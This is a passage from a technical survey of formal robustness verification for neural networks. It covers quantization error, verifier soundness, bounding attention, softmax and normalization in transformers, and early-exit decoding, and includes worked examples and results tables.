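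Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, extended zonotopes to quantized networks. In these networks, each hidden unit rounds its input to the nearest integer and then clamps the result to the range from 0 to a maximum C. The method encloses both operations together between two parallel lines, much as DeepZ encloses a ReLU, and adds one new unknown. If the clamp has no effect, rounding moves the value by at most 1/2, so the slope is 1 and the new generator has size 1/2. If the input can fall below −1/2 but stays below the upper clamp, the rule is

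- slope λ = r/(r − l − 1/2),
- size of the new generator = λ(1/2 − l)/2,

where l is the lowest input and r is the highest input after rounding.

In the running example, suppose the hidden units round their outputs to whole numbers. With l = −1 and r = 3, the slope is 6/7 and the generator has size 9/14. The zonotope bound on the margin falls from 0.15 to −0.6, although the exact minimum is still 0.4. If the units round to multiples of 1/16 instead, the bound is 0.11, which is enough to certify class A.

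Debbas and colleagues use the rule to measure how much quantization can change a network's outputs. They compute one zonotope for the original network and another for the quantized one, then bound the difference. If the possible changes to two logits add up to less than the certified margin between them, the original certificate also holds for the quantized network.

The method was compared with the symbolic analysis in an earlier tool, QEBVerif, on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Its more precise version also places linear inequalities on the unknowns. For the two smallest input regions, this version's error bounds were 70% to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's on average, and it took 65% to 80% less time, though the gains varied with the number of bits. For larger regions, QEBVerif gave tighter bounds. Plain zonotopes were about 300 times faster than QEBVerif on average but gave looser bounds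 than the version with inequalities.

### Wrong verdicts and machine-checked proofs

Verifiers can also give wrong answers because of faults in their own code or in the solvers they call. The yearly verification competition discourages wrong answers through its scoring. Under the 2024 rules, a correct verdict scored 10 points, "unknown" scored none, and a wrong verdict lost 150 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). Guessing therefore raised a verifier's expected score only if the guess had more than a 15 in 16 chance of being scored as correct.

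The organizers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organizers run the network on the proposed counterexample and accept it if it violates the property. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team found that another tool, Marabou, was unsound on a vision-transformer benchmark. Marabou had passed the benchmark's queries to the commercial optimizer Gurobi, which sometimes reported that no counterexample existed where one was expected. A year later, Kaulen and colleagues listed 437 results from the tool SobolBox that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. They eventually want to require tools to supply a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists. A separate program could then check the proof, so users would no longer have to trust the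 verifier.

Another approach is to prove the certification method correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Tobler and colleagues did this for exact arithmetic, and Murray extended the theory to floating point with the proof assistant Rocq. The extension bounds the network's rounding error and gives conditions that rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format. It covers ReLU networks but not networks that use sigmoid or tanh, whose computation adds further rounding errors.

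Murray developed the proofs with ChatGPT and formalized them with Claude Code in about 9,000 lines. Murray then checked the definitions and main theorem statements by hand, because a proof assistant cannot verify that a theorem's statement matches what its author intended. The certifier that users run is a separate Python program, also written with Claude Code, which Rocq did not check. Murray audited it and compared part of its output with that of Tobler's certifier.

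### PT-LiRPA: trading certainty for tighter bounds

Some methods are designed to give bounds that are not certain to hold. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which runs the network on random inputs from the perturbation set to estimate l and u for each neuron. CROWN or a related method then uses these estimates to draw its lines.

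Sampled intervals are usually too narrow. In the running example, suppose the samples put both hidden inputs in [−0.9, 2.9] instead of the true [−1, 3]. At z = 3, the upper line is at 2.98, below the ReLU's output of 3, so the rule is no longer sound. With both lines at the same slope, the bound on the margin rises from 0.15 to 0.19. The new bound is still valid because the true minimum is 0.4, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

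Marzari and colleagues offer two probabilistic guarantees in its place. The weaker one covers only a chosen fraction R of the perturbation set. For one neuron and n samples, they give the probability that the sampled interval covers at least this fraction as 1 − R^n, but this formula strictly applies to only one end of the interval. With 10,000 samples and R = 0.999, the chance of failure is 0.005% for one end and 0.05% for the whole interval.

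An attacker can still choose an input from the uncovered fraction. When the constant in logit A of the running example is 1.9, class B wins on about 1.3% of the square, so a guarantee for 98% of the inputs could be true without covering any of those points.

The stronger guarantee covers the whole perturbation set. It widens each interval by an amount estimated from the most extreme samples. For the lower end, the amount is

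(Y2 − Y1)/((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where Y1 and Y2 are the two lowest sampled values, a describes how the values thin out towards the minimum, and p is the allowed chance of error at each end. The interval for one neuron is then correct with probability at least 1 − 2p. For a network with m neurons, all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

This probability is over the random draw of samples, not over the inputs. If the draw was unlucky, the certificate may be false, and an attacker may be able to find a counterexample every time. The guarantee also assumes that the extreme values follow a particular type of distribution, and the method must estimate *a* from the samples.

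With the tighter intervals, the certified radius, averaged over ten images per network, was 1.6 to 3.6 times that of CROWN and 1.4 to 1.9 times that of newer methods such as α-CROWN and β-CROWN. Drawing 350,000 samples for each set of bounds added less than a second to the running time. The next table shows the effect on α,β-CROWN for queries from earlier competitions.

| Benchmark | Queries | Certified, without | Certified, with PT-LiRPA | Left open, without | Left open, with PT-LiRPA | Total time, without | Total time, with PT-LiRPA |
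|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 45 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 90 s | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10, uneven brightness | 72 | 69 | 71 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 15 | 21 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

Marzari and colleagues state that these results hold with at least 99% confidence for the whole network, but another of their experiments makes this doubtful. On an MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, PT-LiRPA gave tighter bounds than α-CROWN only when p was at least about 0.005. With p that large, even 1,024 neurons make 1 − 2mp negative, so the formula gives no guarantee. Reaching 99% confidence for the whole network would require p to be about 0.000005, but in the same experiment the bounds became looser than α-CROWN's as p approached zero. Branch and bound weakens the guarantee further,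 because each subproblem draws new samples and adds its own chance of error, which 1 − 2mp does not include.

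## Bounding attention, softmax and normalization in transformers

The soundness theorem applies to any network in which every step has a sound rule. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use products of two varying quantities, softmax inside the network, and normalization, all of which a plain ReLU network lacks. Sound rules exist for all three, but their errors build up quickly with depth.

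### Why attention is harder to bound than a ReLU layer

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token i, it computes three vectors from the token's current state by matrix multiplication: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score of token j for token i is s_ij = q_i·k_j/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights that sum to 1,

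a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik),

and the output for token i is the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij·v_j. A layer runs several such "heads" side by side and adds their results to the residual stream, the running vector that each token carries from layer to layer. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately and adds its own update.

A ReLU has one input, so two lines are enough to enclose it. The product of a query coordinate and a key coordinate has two varying inputs, and its graph is a saddle, which bends up in one direction and down in another. Multiplying the attention weights by the values poses the same problem. Softmax also couples all positions, because raising one score lowers the weight of every other token. After one layer, a change to a single word can therefore affect the vectors at every position.

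### Four planes around a product

Suppose that x lies in [lx, ux] and y in [ly, uy]. The quantities x − lx and y − ly are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out (x − lx)(y − ly) ≥ 0 gives a plane that lies below xy everywhere in the box. The other three corners give three more planes:

- xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly,
- xy ≥ uy·x + ux·y − ux·uy,
- xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy,
- xy ≤ ly·x + ux·y − ux·ly.

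Each plane touches the saddle along two edges of the box and is furthest from it at the opposite corner, where the gap equals the product of the two interval widths. Halving both widths therefore cuts the largest gap to a quarter.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses these planes to extend CROWN to attention. For every product, it takes the first lower plane and the first upper plane in the list, and it proves that no other plane has a smaller average gap over the box. Each plane takes a small, fixed number of operations to compute, which matters because a layer with n tokens and d coordinates per head needs n²·d products for the scores of one head alone.

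Carrying linear bounds backwards through attention takes a lot of computation because the verifier needs coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues passed linear bounds forwards through the attention layers and used backward substitution only for the layers in between. On small one-word tests, this took 26 seconds, compared with 140 for the fully backward method, and certified almost the same radius (0.946 against 0.947). A fully forward method took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599.

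Their models classified Yelp reviews and film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. The perturbation set was an L2 ball around the embedding of one word. The next table gives average certified radii. Its last column gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the answer. No certified radius can exceed this distance.

| Dataset | Layers | IBP | Shi and colleagues | Nearest word that changes the answer |
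|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Going from one layer to three leaves the last column almost unchanged, but the certified radius on Yelp falls from 48% of that limit to 7%, so the loss comes mostly from the bounds rather than the models. IBP's radius shrinks by a factor of more than 400,000 over the same range. Shi and colleagues did not try pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

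### Combining two planes through a ReLU

A fixed choice of plane can be a poor one. In the running example, take the product of the two hidden inputs, z1·z2. Both lie in [−1, 3], and the product equals x1² − x2², which ranges from −1 to 4 over the square. The two upper planes are

- 3·z1 − z2 + 3 = 2·x1 + 4·x2 + 3,
- −z1 + 3·z2 + 3 = 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 3.

Each upper bound reaches 11 somewhere in the square, which is worse than the interval bound of 9. The average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound. Here the average is 2·x1 + 3, because x2 cancels, and it never exceeds 7 in the square.

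| Method | Bounds on z1·z2 |
|---|---|
| Exact range | [−1, 4] |
| IBP | [−3, 9] |
| One fixed plane on each side | [−5, 11] |
| Best blend of two planes on each side | [−3, 7] |

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, built a verifier called BuFFeT on such blends. If U1 and U2 are the two upper planes, the smaller of them is always a valid bound, and

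min(U1, U2) = U1 − ReLU(U1 − U2).

This bound is piecewise linear because it contains a ReLU, and carrying it through the network would make the number of cases grow exponentially. BuFFeT instead replaces the ReLU with CROWN's linear lower bound, whose slope α is between 0 and 1, which gives the single plane (1 − α)·U1 + α·U2. Setting α = 0 gives U1, the plane used by Shi and colleagues, and α = 1 gives U2. BuFFeT combines the lower planes in the same way.

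One version of the tool, r-BuFFeT, picks α = 0 or α = 1 by the area rule that CROWN and DeepPoly use for ordinary ReLUs. The rule requires a range for U1 − U2. If that range is computed only from the intervals of the two factors, it is always symmetric around zero and the two values of α tie under the rule, so the choice is informative only with a tighter range. The other version, o-BuFFeT, uses gradient descent to search for the best α for each product, as α-CROWN does for each neuron.

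Liu and colleagues ran 140 one-word robustness tasks on each of ten sentiment classifiers, with L1 balls around the embeddings. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. The new planes made little difference with one layer, but with six layers r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times those of the older method, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT the radii were up to about 2.7 times as large. These figures are best cases, not averages.

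r-BuFFeT took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the older method, while o-BuFFeT took 34 to 97 times as long. For a six-layer SST model, the average time to find the largest certifiable radius rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, arrived at the same blends without the ReLU. They point out that every blend has the same average gap as the planes it combines, so the average gap cannot be used to predict which blend will prove a given claim. Their optimized blends beat the fixed planes in more than 85% of cases on models with up to three layers, but the average gain was modest. For the three-layer Yelp model, the average L2 radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142. One query took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the fixed planes.

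All of these are radii of balls in embedding space. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a ball may contain few points that correspond to real words, so a larger radius may not cover any additional sentences.

### Softmax as a chain of simple steps

Shi and colleagues bound softmax in four steps: they take the exponential of each score, add the exponentials, take the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply it by each exponential. The exponential curves upwards, so a chord bounds it from above and a tangent from below. The tangent must stay positive over the whole score interval, or the bounds on the sum could include zero and its reciprocal would be unbounded. They therefore make the tangent touch the curve less than 1 above the lower end of the interval. They also bound the reciprocal with a chord and a tangent, and they use the product planes for the final multiplication.

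The chain gives loose bounds because the same exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and interval arithmetic bounds the two separately. A single token always has weight 1, but if its score lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic through the four steps puts the weight between 0.37 and 2.72. Linear bounds preserve some of the dependence between numerator and denominator, but not all of it.

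*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei et al., 2023) derives curved bounds for softmax as a whole and uses their tangent planes inside a linear-bound verifier. On three small attention networks for MNIST, the verifier certified many more of 500 test images with these planes than with the older linear bounds.

### Vertex-Softmax: the exact minimum over score intervals

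Softmax bounds of this kind enclose the attention weights first and only then ask how the weights affect the margin. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, reversed the order. Suppose that c_j is the contribution to the margin if all the attention goes to token j. The quantity to minimize over the score intervals is then Σ_j c_j·a_j. With y_j = exp(s_j), this is a weighted average of the c_j:

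Σ_j c_j·y_j / Σ_j y_j,

where each y_j ranges over its own positive interval.

Now hold every y except y_i fixed. Let A be the sum of c_j·y_j over the other tokens, and D the sum of their y_j. The average becomes (c_i·y_i + A)/(y_i + D), and its derivative with respect to y_i is

(c_i·D − A)/(y_i + D)².

The derivative's numerator does not contain y_i and its denominator is positive, so the derivative either has the same sign over the whole interval or is zero throughout. The average is therefore smallest at one end of the interval. Starting from any minimum, we can move each token's score in turn to such an end without raising the average, so some corner of the box of scores attains the minimum.

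A box with K tokens has 2^K corners, but only K + 1 of them need checking. Tokens whose c_j is below the minimum average pull the average down, so they should have their highest scores, and tokens whose c_j is above it should have their lowest. If the tokens are sorted by increasing c_j, the minimum is therefore at a corner where the first m tokens have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest, for some m from 0 to K. Running sums make all K + 1 checks fast, so sorting takes most of the time.

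For three tokens, let c = (−1, 0, 2) and let every score lie between 0 and ln 3, so that every y_j lies between 1 and 3.

| Tokens at their highest score | y | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 1) | 0.33 |
| first | (3, 1, 1) | −0.20 |
| first and second | (3, 3, 1) | −0.14 |
| all | (3, 3, 3) | 0.33 |

The exact minimum is −0.20. Running the four-step chain with intervals puts each weight between 1/9 and 1 and gives a bound of −0.78. Even the exact interval for each weight, from 1/7 to 3/5, gives a bound of −0.31. That bound combines a first weight of 3/5 with a third weight of 1/7, but the third weight is always 1/5 when the first is 3/5.

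No sound method that uses only the c_j and the score intervals can return a higher bound. In a real network, the values also vary, so the verifier uses a lower bound for each c_j. This is sound because attention weights are never negative.

### What the exact softmax step gains

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built the step into Vertex-CROWN, a CROWN-style verifier, and tested it on small image classifiers that treat image patches as tokens. The table gives the share of correctly classified MNIST images that each method certified.

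| Task | Tokens | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 versus 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 versus 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 versus 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 versus 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large with two classes, but with ten classes most images remain uncertified. Adding a residual connection and a feed-forward network after the attention also limits the gains. For such a block trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the certified share of all test images at ε = 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, while the model classified 70.8% correctly. The calculations used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, without outward rounding.

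On selected small attention blocks, the method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per query, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN and several minutes for branch and bound. On one of these blocks, it certified 62.5% of queries, while branch and bound certified 50% with a limit of ten minutes per query. α-CROWN did better on a block with a residual connection, where its free slopes had more to adjust.

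Longer sequences were much harder to certify. In synthetic tests with 600 trials per length, Vertex-CROWN certified 18% of trials with four tokens, 5.3% with eight, 0.7% with sixteen, and none with 32, 64 or 128. This is partly because the task itself got harder, as the smallest margin that attacks found fell from an average of 0.25 with four tokens to 0.01 with 128. But the average lower bound at 128 tokens was −0.53, so the bounds were also far too loose to prove even the claims that were true.

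The softmax step is already exact for the given intervals, so a tighter result needs information that the intervals leave out. All the scores for one token share the same query, so they cannot all reach their worst cases independently. A token's scores and value vector also depend on the same underlying vector. Adding up the worst cases of different rows of attention loses precision as well, because there may be no single input that produces them all.

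*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) keeps more of these dependencies by enclosing softmax with polynomials in shared unknowns instead of straight lines. It writes each softmax output as a_j = exp(s_j − log Σ_k exp(s_k)), which replaces the division with a subtraction. The tests covered controllers and classifiers up to MNIST, not language models.

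### Multi-norm zonotopes

Ordinary zonotopes waste precision when the perturbation set is an L2 ball around a word's embedding. DeepT, a verifier that Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, avoids this with multi-norm zonotopes. These have two groups of unknowns:

x = c + Aφ + Be,

where every e_i lies between −1 and 1 as before, while the vector φ as a whole has an L1 or L2 norm of at most 1. For an L2 ball, the radius of a coordinate is the Euclidean length of its row in A plus the sum of the absolute values of its row in B.

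If the input in the running example lies in the disc of radius 1 around (1, 0), the hidden input z1 = 1 + φ1 + φ2 ranges over 1 ± √2. The square around the disc gives the wider range 1 ± 2. Applying the DeepZ rule for ReLUs to the narrower range gives a lower bound of 0.34 on the margin, compared with 0.15 from an ordinary zonotope around the square. The exact minimum over the disc is 0.4.

Zonotopes can bound a product by multiplying out the two formulas. Over the original square,

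z1·z2 = (1 + e1 + e2)(1 + e1 − e2) = 1 + 2·e1 + e1² − e2².

The linear part stays unchanged, and a new unknown replaces the squared terms, whose sum lies between −1 and 1. This bounds the product between −2 and 4, which is much closer to the exact range of −1 to 4 than the bounds from the planes. The drawback is that multiplying two zonotopes with 1,000 shared unknowns produces a million pairs of terms.

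Softmax can also be written as a_j = 1/Σ_k exp(s_k − s_j), which suits zonotopes. Subtracting the scores first lets their shared unknowns cancel, and the formula needs no final multiplication. For a single token, it gives a weight of exactly 1.

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports that its verifier, DeepT, certifies radii that are on average 28 times larger than those of earlier methods. Huang and colleagues, however, judge that DeepT certifies no more than Shi and colleagues' backward method but is faster. The two comparisons probably refer to different versions of Shi and colleagues' verifier, one of which is faster but less precise. Bonaert and colleagues also certified classifiers on long sentences in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

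### Normalization, GELU and SiLU

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each coordinate, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Subtracting the mean is linear, so linear bounds and zonotopes handle it exactly. RMS normalization, which many newer language models use, does not subtract the mean and divides by the square root of the average squared coordinate.

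Normalization is hard to bound because it divides by the standard deviation. Shi and colleagues break the division into squares, a sum, a square root, a reciprocal and a product, each with its own linear bounds. As in softmax, this separates a numerator from a denominator that depends on it. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, which are t and −t after subtracting the mean, with t between 1 and 3. The standard deviation is t, so the first normalized coordinate is always 1, but interval arithmetic puts it between 1/3 and 3.

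The bounds become much looser if the enclosure allows the standard deviation to approach zero. Models add a small constant under the square root to prevent division by zero, but with a constant of 0.00001, the reciprocal of the root can still reach 316. A verifier can tighten the bounds by using the fact that RMS normalization, before its learned scale, never returns a vector longer than √n, where n is the number of coordinates.

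Many studies avoid the division by changing the model. Shi and colleagues removed it in their main experiments, which left only linear operations in the normalization and kept accuracy about the same. Liu and colleagues did the same in their standard models. The small vision transformers in the verification competition instead use batch normalization, which is affine after training. These changes are not possible for an existing language model whose answers must stay the same.

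GELU and SiLU, the smooth activations in most language models, are easier to bound. GELU multiplies its input by the normal distribution's cumulative probability, and SiLU (also called Swish) multiplies it by the sigmoid. Each has a single input, so two parallel lines can enclose it over the input range. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe the general form as a line plus an error interval. For an activation f and a line of slope λ, a verifier finds this interval by taking the smallest and largest values of f(z) − λz at both ends of the input range and at every point in between where the slope of f equals λ.

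On [−1, 3], the chord of SiLU has a slope of 0.78. SiLU(z) − 0.78·z is 0.51 at both ends and reaches its minimum of −0.08 near z = 0.6. The gap between the parallel upper and lower bounding lines is therefore 0.59, compared with 0.75 for ReLU on the same interval. However, Llama and many other models multiply the activated value by a second linear function of the same input, which adds another product of two varying quantities to every feed-forward unit.

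### The size of transformer that verifiers can handle

Most certificates for whole transformers cover small classifiers trained for the purpose. The largest models in the table below are language models, but their certificates cover one layer at a time.

| Work | Largest models | What each certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 3 layers | the whole text classifier, with one or two words perturbed |
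| Huang and colleagues | 3 layers | the whole text classifier, with one or two words perturbed |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 layers, and the 4-layer TinyBERT | the whole text classifier, with one word perturbed |
| Rezazadeh and Davoodi | 1 layer | the whole image classifier |
| Ladner and Althoff | GPT-2 (12 layers) to Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | one part of one layer |

The text classifiers have two classes and need only one margin, whereas GPT-2, with 50,257 tokens, needs 50,256.

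Ladner and Althoff wanted to check networks that researchers use to interpret language models. One kind, the transcoder, imitates a layer's feed-forward network with hidden units that are rarely active and easier to label. The certificate states that the outputs of the two networks differ by at most δ in every coordinate, for every input in a box. The verifier uses zonotopes and proceeds as follows:

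1. It applies the interval rule to the transcoder's hidden units, which is exact for one affine layer and a box.
2. It chooses a line and an error interval for each unit's activation.
3. It multiplies the transcoder's weights and the slopes of these lines into a single matrix, so it never has to store a zonotope for the very wide hidden layer.
4. It encloses the feed-forward network in the same form, as a matrix plus an error interval.
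5. It subtracts one matrix from the other before applying the result to the box, so the parts that agree cancel.

The median check took about 1.4 minutes per text and layer on a laptop. The same method works for sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the residual stream itself. The certified δ was below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2 and larger for those at later layers. Attacks also found larger differences at those layers, so loose bounds were not the only cause of the increase. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in the loss reduced its certified δ by about 90%.

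These certificates start from sets of internal states rather than from the text. Ladner and Althoff replaced words with synonyms, ran the model, and built each layer's input set around the states they observed. A sentence outside the sample could produce a state outside the set, where the certificate would not apply. They did not compute the sets by passing bounds through the earlier layers because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. Even when such bounds can be computed, they are often too loose to be useful.

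Ladner and Althoff propose verifying the model block by block. Each block gets a box of allowed inputs, and the verifier has to prove that the block's outputs fall inside the next block's box. If this works for every block, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole model. It does not work yet. For example, the box for the layer-6 autoencoder of GPT-2 was about five times too small. Enlarging a box loosens that block's own bounds, which can push its outputs outside the next box. They suggest using more computation on each block or retraining blocks to respond less strongly to changes in their inputs.

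Some of the claims may also be false. In the reported tests, replacing a single word with a synonym changed the underlying model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, so no verifier could certify those predictions against such a replacement.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi list other methods that provide guarantees for full-size language models. These methods certify a filter placed around the model, give statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts, or monitor the model's actions while it runs. Their guarantees do not concern the model's internal computation, so they do not have to bound attention and can be applied to far larger models.

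## Early exit in decoding and the two properties one could certify

A language model solves a new classification problem for every token it writes. It multiplies the last token's final residual-stream vector by an output matrix to get the logits. Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest logit, adds it to the text and repeats. Many deployed systems instead sample from the most probable tokens, but greedy decoding is simpler because the logits alone determine the choice.

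A language model normally runs every layer for every token. As Kaplan notes in *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), a predictable "the" takes as much computation as the last digit of a sum. Early exit tries to avoid this by predicting easy tokens from an intermediate layer.

### The exit rule

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, gave the rule its standard form, under the name CALM:

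1. After layer i, apply the output layer to the intermediate state to get trial logits.
2. Compute a confidence c between 0 and 1.
3. If c is at least the threshold λ, emit the argmax of the trial logits and skip the remaining layers. Otherwise, run layer i + 1 and try again.
4. If no earlier layer passes, use the last layer as usual.

They tried three measures of confidence: the gap between the two largest softmax probabilities, the cosine similarity between the states before and after a layer, and a small classifier trained to predict whether the layer's argmax matches the last layer's. The probability gap let the model skip the most layers, but each check requires multiplying by the whole output matrix. According to Kaplan, one such check takes as much computation as 5.0 ordinary layers in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.4 layers in one with 7 billion.

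CALM can also lower λ as the text grows, because an early mistake affects more later tokens. Its statistical calibration of λ limits the average difference between whole texts generated with and without early exit, but doesn't guarantee anything about a single token.

The output matrix is trained to work with final-layer states and often predicts poorly from earlier ones. Kaplan found that the matrix gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time when applied halfway through a model with 0.5 billion parameters. A token is acceptable if it is among the full-depth model's top tokens, counted from the most probable down until their probabilities total 90%. Multiplying the state by a fitted matrix, called a readout, before applying the output matrix raised the rate to between 61% and 78%. Schuster and colleagues instead trained the model itself to predict well from every layer.

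Two other kinds of early stopping go by similar names. A looped model applies the same block of layers several times and can stop after fewer rounds. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and can stop once it has reached an answer. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a predictor to detect that point. With this kind of stopping, each token still passes through every layer, and the goal is to preserve the final answer rather than the next token.

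### Confident at layer 10, different at layer 32

Suppose a 32-layer model with a vocabulary of only three tokens has to continue "The capital of Australia is". The numbers are invented.

| Token | Logit at layer 10 | Probability | Logit at layer 32 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 8 | 97.6% | 9 | 11.9% |
| Canberra | 4 | 1.8% | 11 | 88.0% |
| Melbourne | 3 | 0.7% | 4 | 0.1% |

The probability gap at layer 10 is 0.96, so with λ = 0.9 the model exits and emits "Sydney". At full depth it would have chosen "Canberra", because layers 11 to 32 change Sydney's margin over Canberra from 4 to −2. The confidence at layer 10 depends only on the logits at that layer, but the later layers still add updates to the residual stream. With a higher λ, those updates must be larger to reverse the choice, but λ does not limit how large they can be.

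Wen and Feng (2026), in *SpecBound*, found that the shallow layers of real models also often give high confidence to wrong tokens, probably because ordinary training penalizes errors only at the last layer. They divide the logits at layer ℓ of L by 1 + α(1 − ℓ/L) before the softmax, which lowers confidence most in the shallowest layers. With their setting of α = 0.2, Sydney's probability in the example would fall only from 97.6% to 96.0%, so it would still pass a threshold of 0.9. For exactness, Wen and Feng treat the early tokens as a draft and run the remaining layers on them afterwards, rather than relying on this correction.

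*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports the same overconfidence in 32-layer models and allows no exit before layer 16. That cutoff worked on the tasks tested, but other tasks may need a different one.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) read the intermediate states of four models with trained readouts and found that later layers replaced about 60% to 80% of the tokens ranked first in early layers. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When Pythia gave a three-token answer to a factual prompt, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

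*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern in one response by the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B. Connecting words settled in shallow layers, but the answer and the results after "+" and "=" settled only in deep layers. The tokens that decide whether an answer is correct therefore seem to be among the riskiest to emit early.

### Agreement and robustness

Write N(x) for the full-depth network's answer to the input x, and E(x) for the answer of the same network with exits. There are two different claims one could try to prove about E:

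- **Agreement at x:** E(x) = N(x).
- **Robustness around x:** E(x') = E(x) for every x' in the perturbation set S.

Agreement concerns two computations on the same input, whereas robustness concerns one network's answers to many inputs. Adding an exit to the running example shows that neither property implies the other.

A network with exits can be robust without agreeing with the full-depth network. If the example network has an exit whose logits are always 0 for A and 5 for B, that exit is 99.3% confident in B whatever the input. The network with exits then answers B throughout the square, so it is robust there. The full-depth network answers A throughout the square, so the two disagree at every point in it.

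*Agreement without robustness.* Lowering the constant in logit A from 2.4 to 1.9 makes B win at full depth in a thin strip along the lower edge of the square. Suppose an exit before the ReLUs has logits z1 + 1.9 for A and z2 for B, and fires when either class has a probability above 0.8. Its margin for A is 1.9 + 2·x2, so it fires when this exceeds ln 4 (about 1.39), that is, when x2 is above about −0.26. The full-depth network also answers A at these points. All other inputs run through the whole network, so the two networks agree everywhere in the square. But the network with the exit is not robust, since it answers A at the centre and B at (1, −1).

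If E and N are both robust over S and agree at one point in S, they agree at every point in S, because neither answer changes within S. Using this to certify agreement would require proving the full-depth network robust, which verifiers cannot yet do for a large language model.

Early exit leaves the output unchanged only if every token chosen early matches the one the full model would choose. The prompt is known exactly, so robustness to other prompts does not help. Running the remaining layers would show whether the tokens match, but it would use the computation that the exit was meant to save. A useful certificate has to rule out a change of token with less computation than those layers require.

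### Robustness proofs for networks with exits

*Bridging Efficiency and Safety* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2025) extended formal verification to classifiers with early exits. Each exit is a fully connected layer followed by softmax, and the network stops there when some class has a probability above a threshold T, usually 0.9.

The usual margin condition does not fit such a network because different inputs can leave by different exits. A rival class might win at the second exit on an input that has already left by the first with the right answer, and this would not be a real counterexample. Elboher and colleagues therefore define a counterexample as an input in the ball that meets two conditions:

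- a rival class wins at some exit, by passing the threshold there or, at the last layer, by having a higher logit than the original winner w,
- w has not passed the threshold at any earlier exit.

Their basic algorithm goes through the exits in order and asks a standard verifier about every rival at each one. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that would mean 50,256 queries per exit. An improved version first tries two shortcuts at each early exit:

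1. If w's probability is above T for every input in the ball, every input that gets this far leaves here with the answer w. The proof is complete, and the verifier can ignore the later layers.
2. If w's probability is always above 1 − T, no rival can exceed T. The algorithm moves on to the next exit without checking the rivals one by one.

Both versions are sound and complete if the underlying verifier is.

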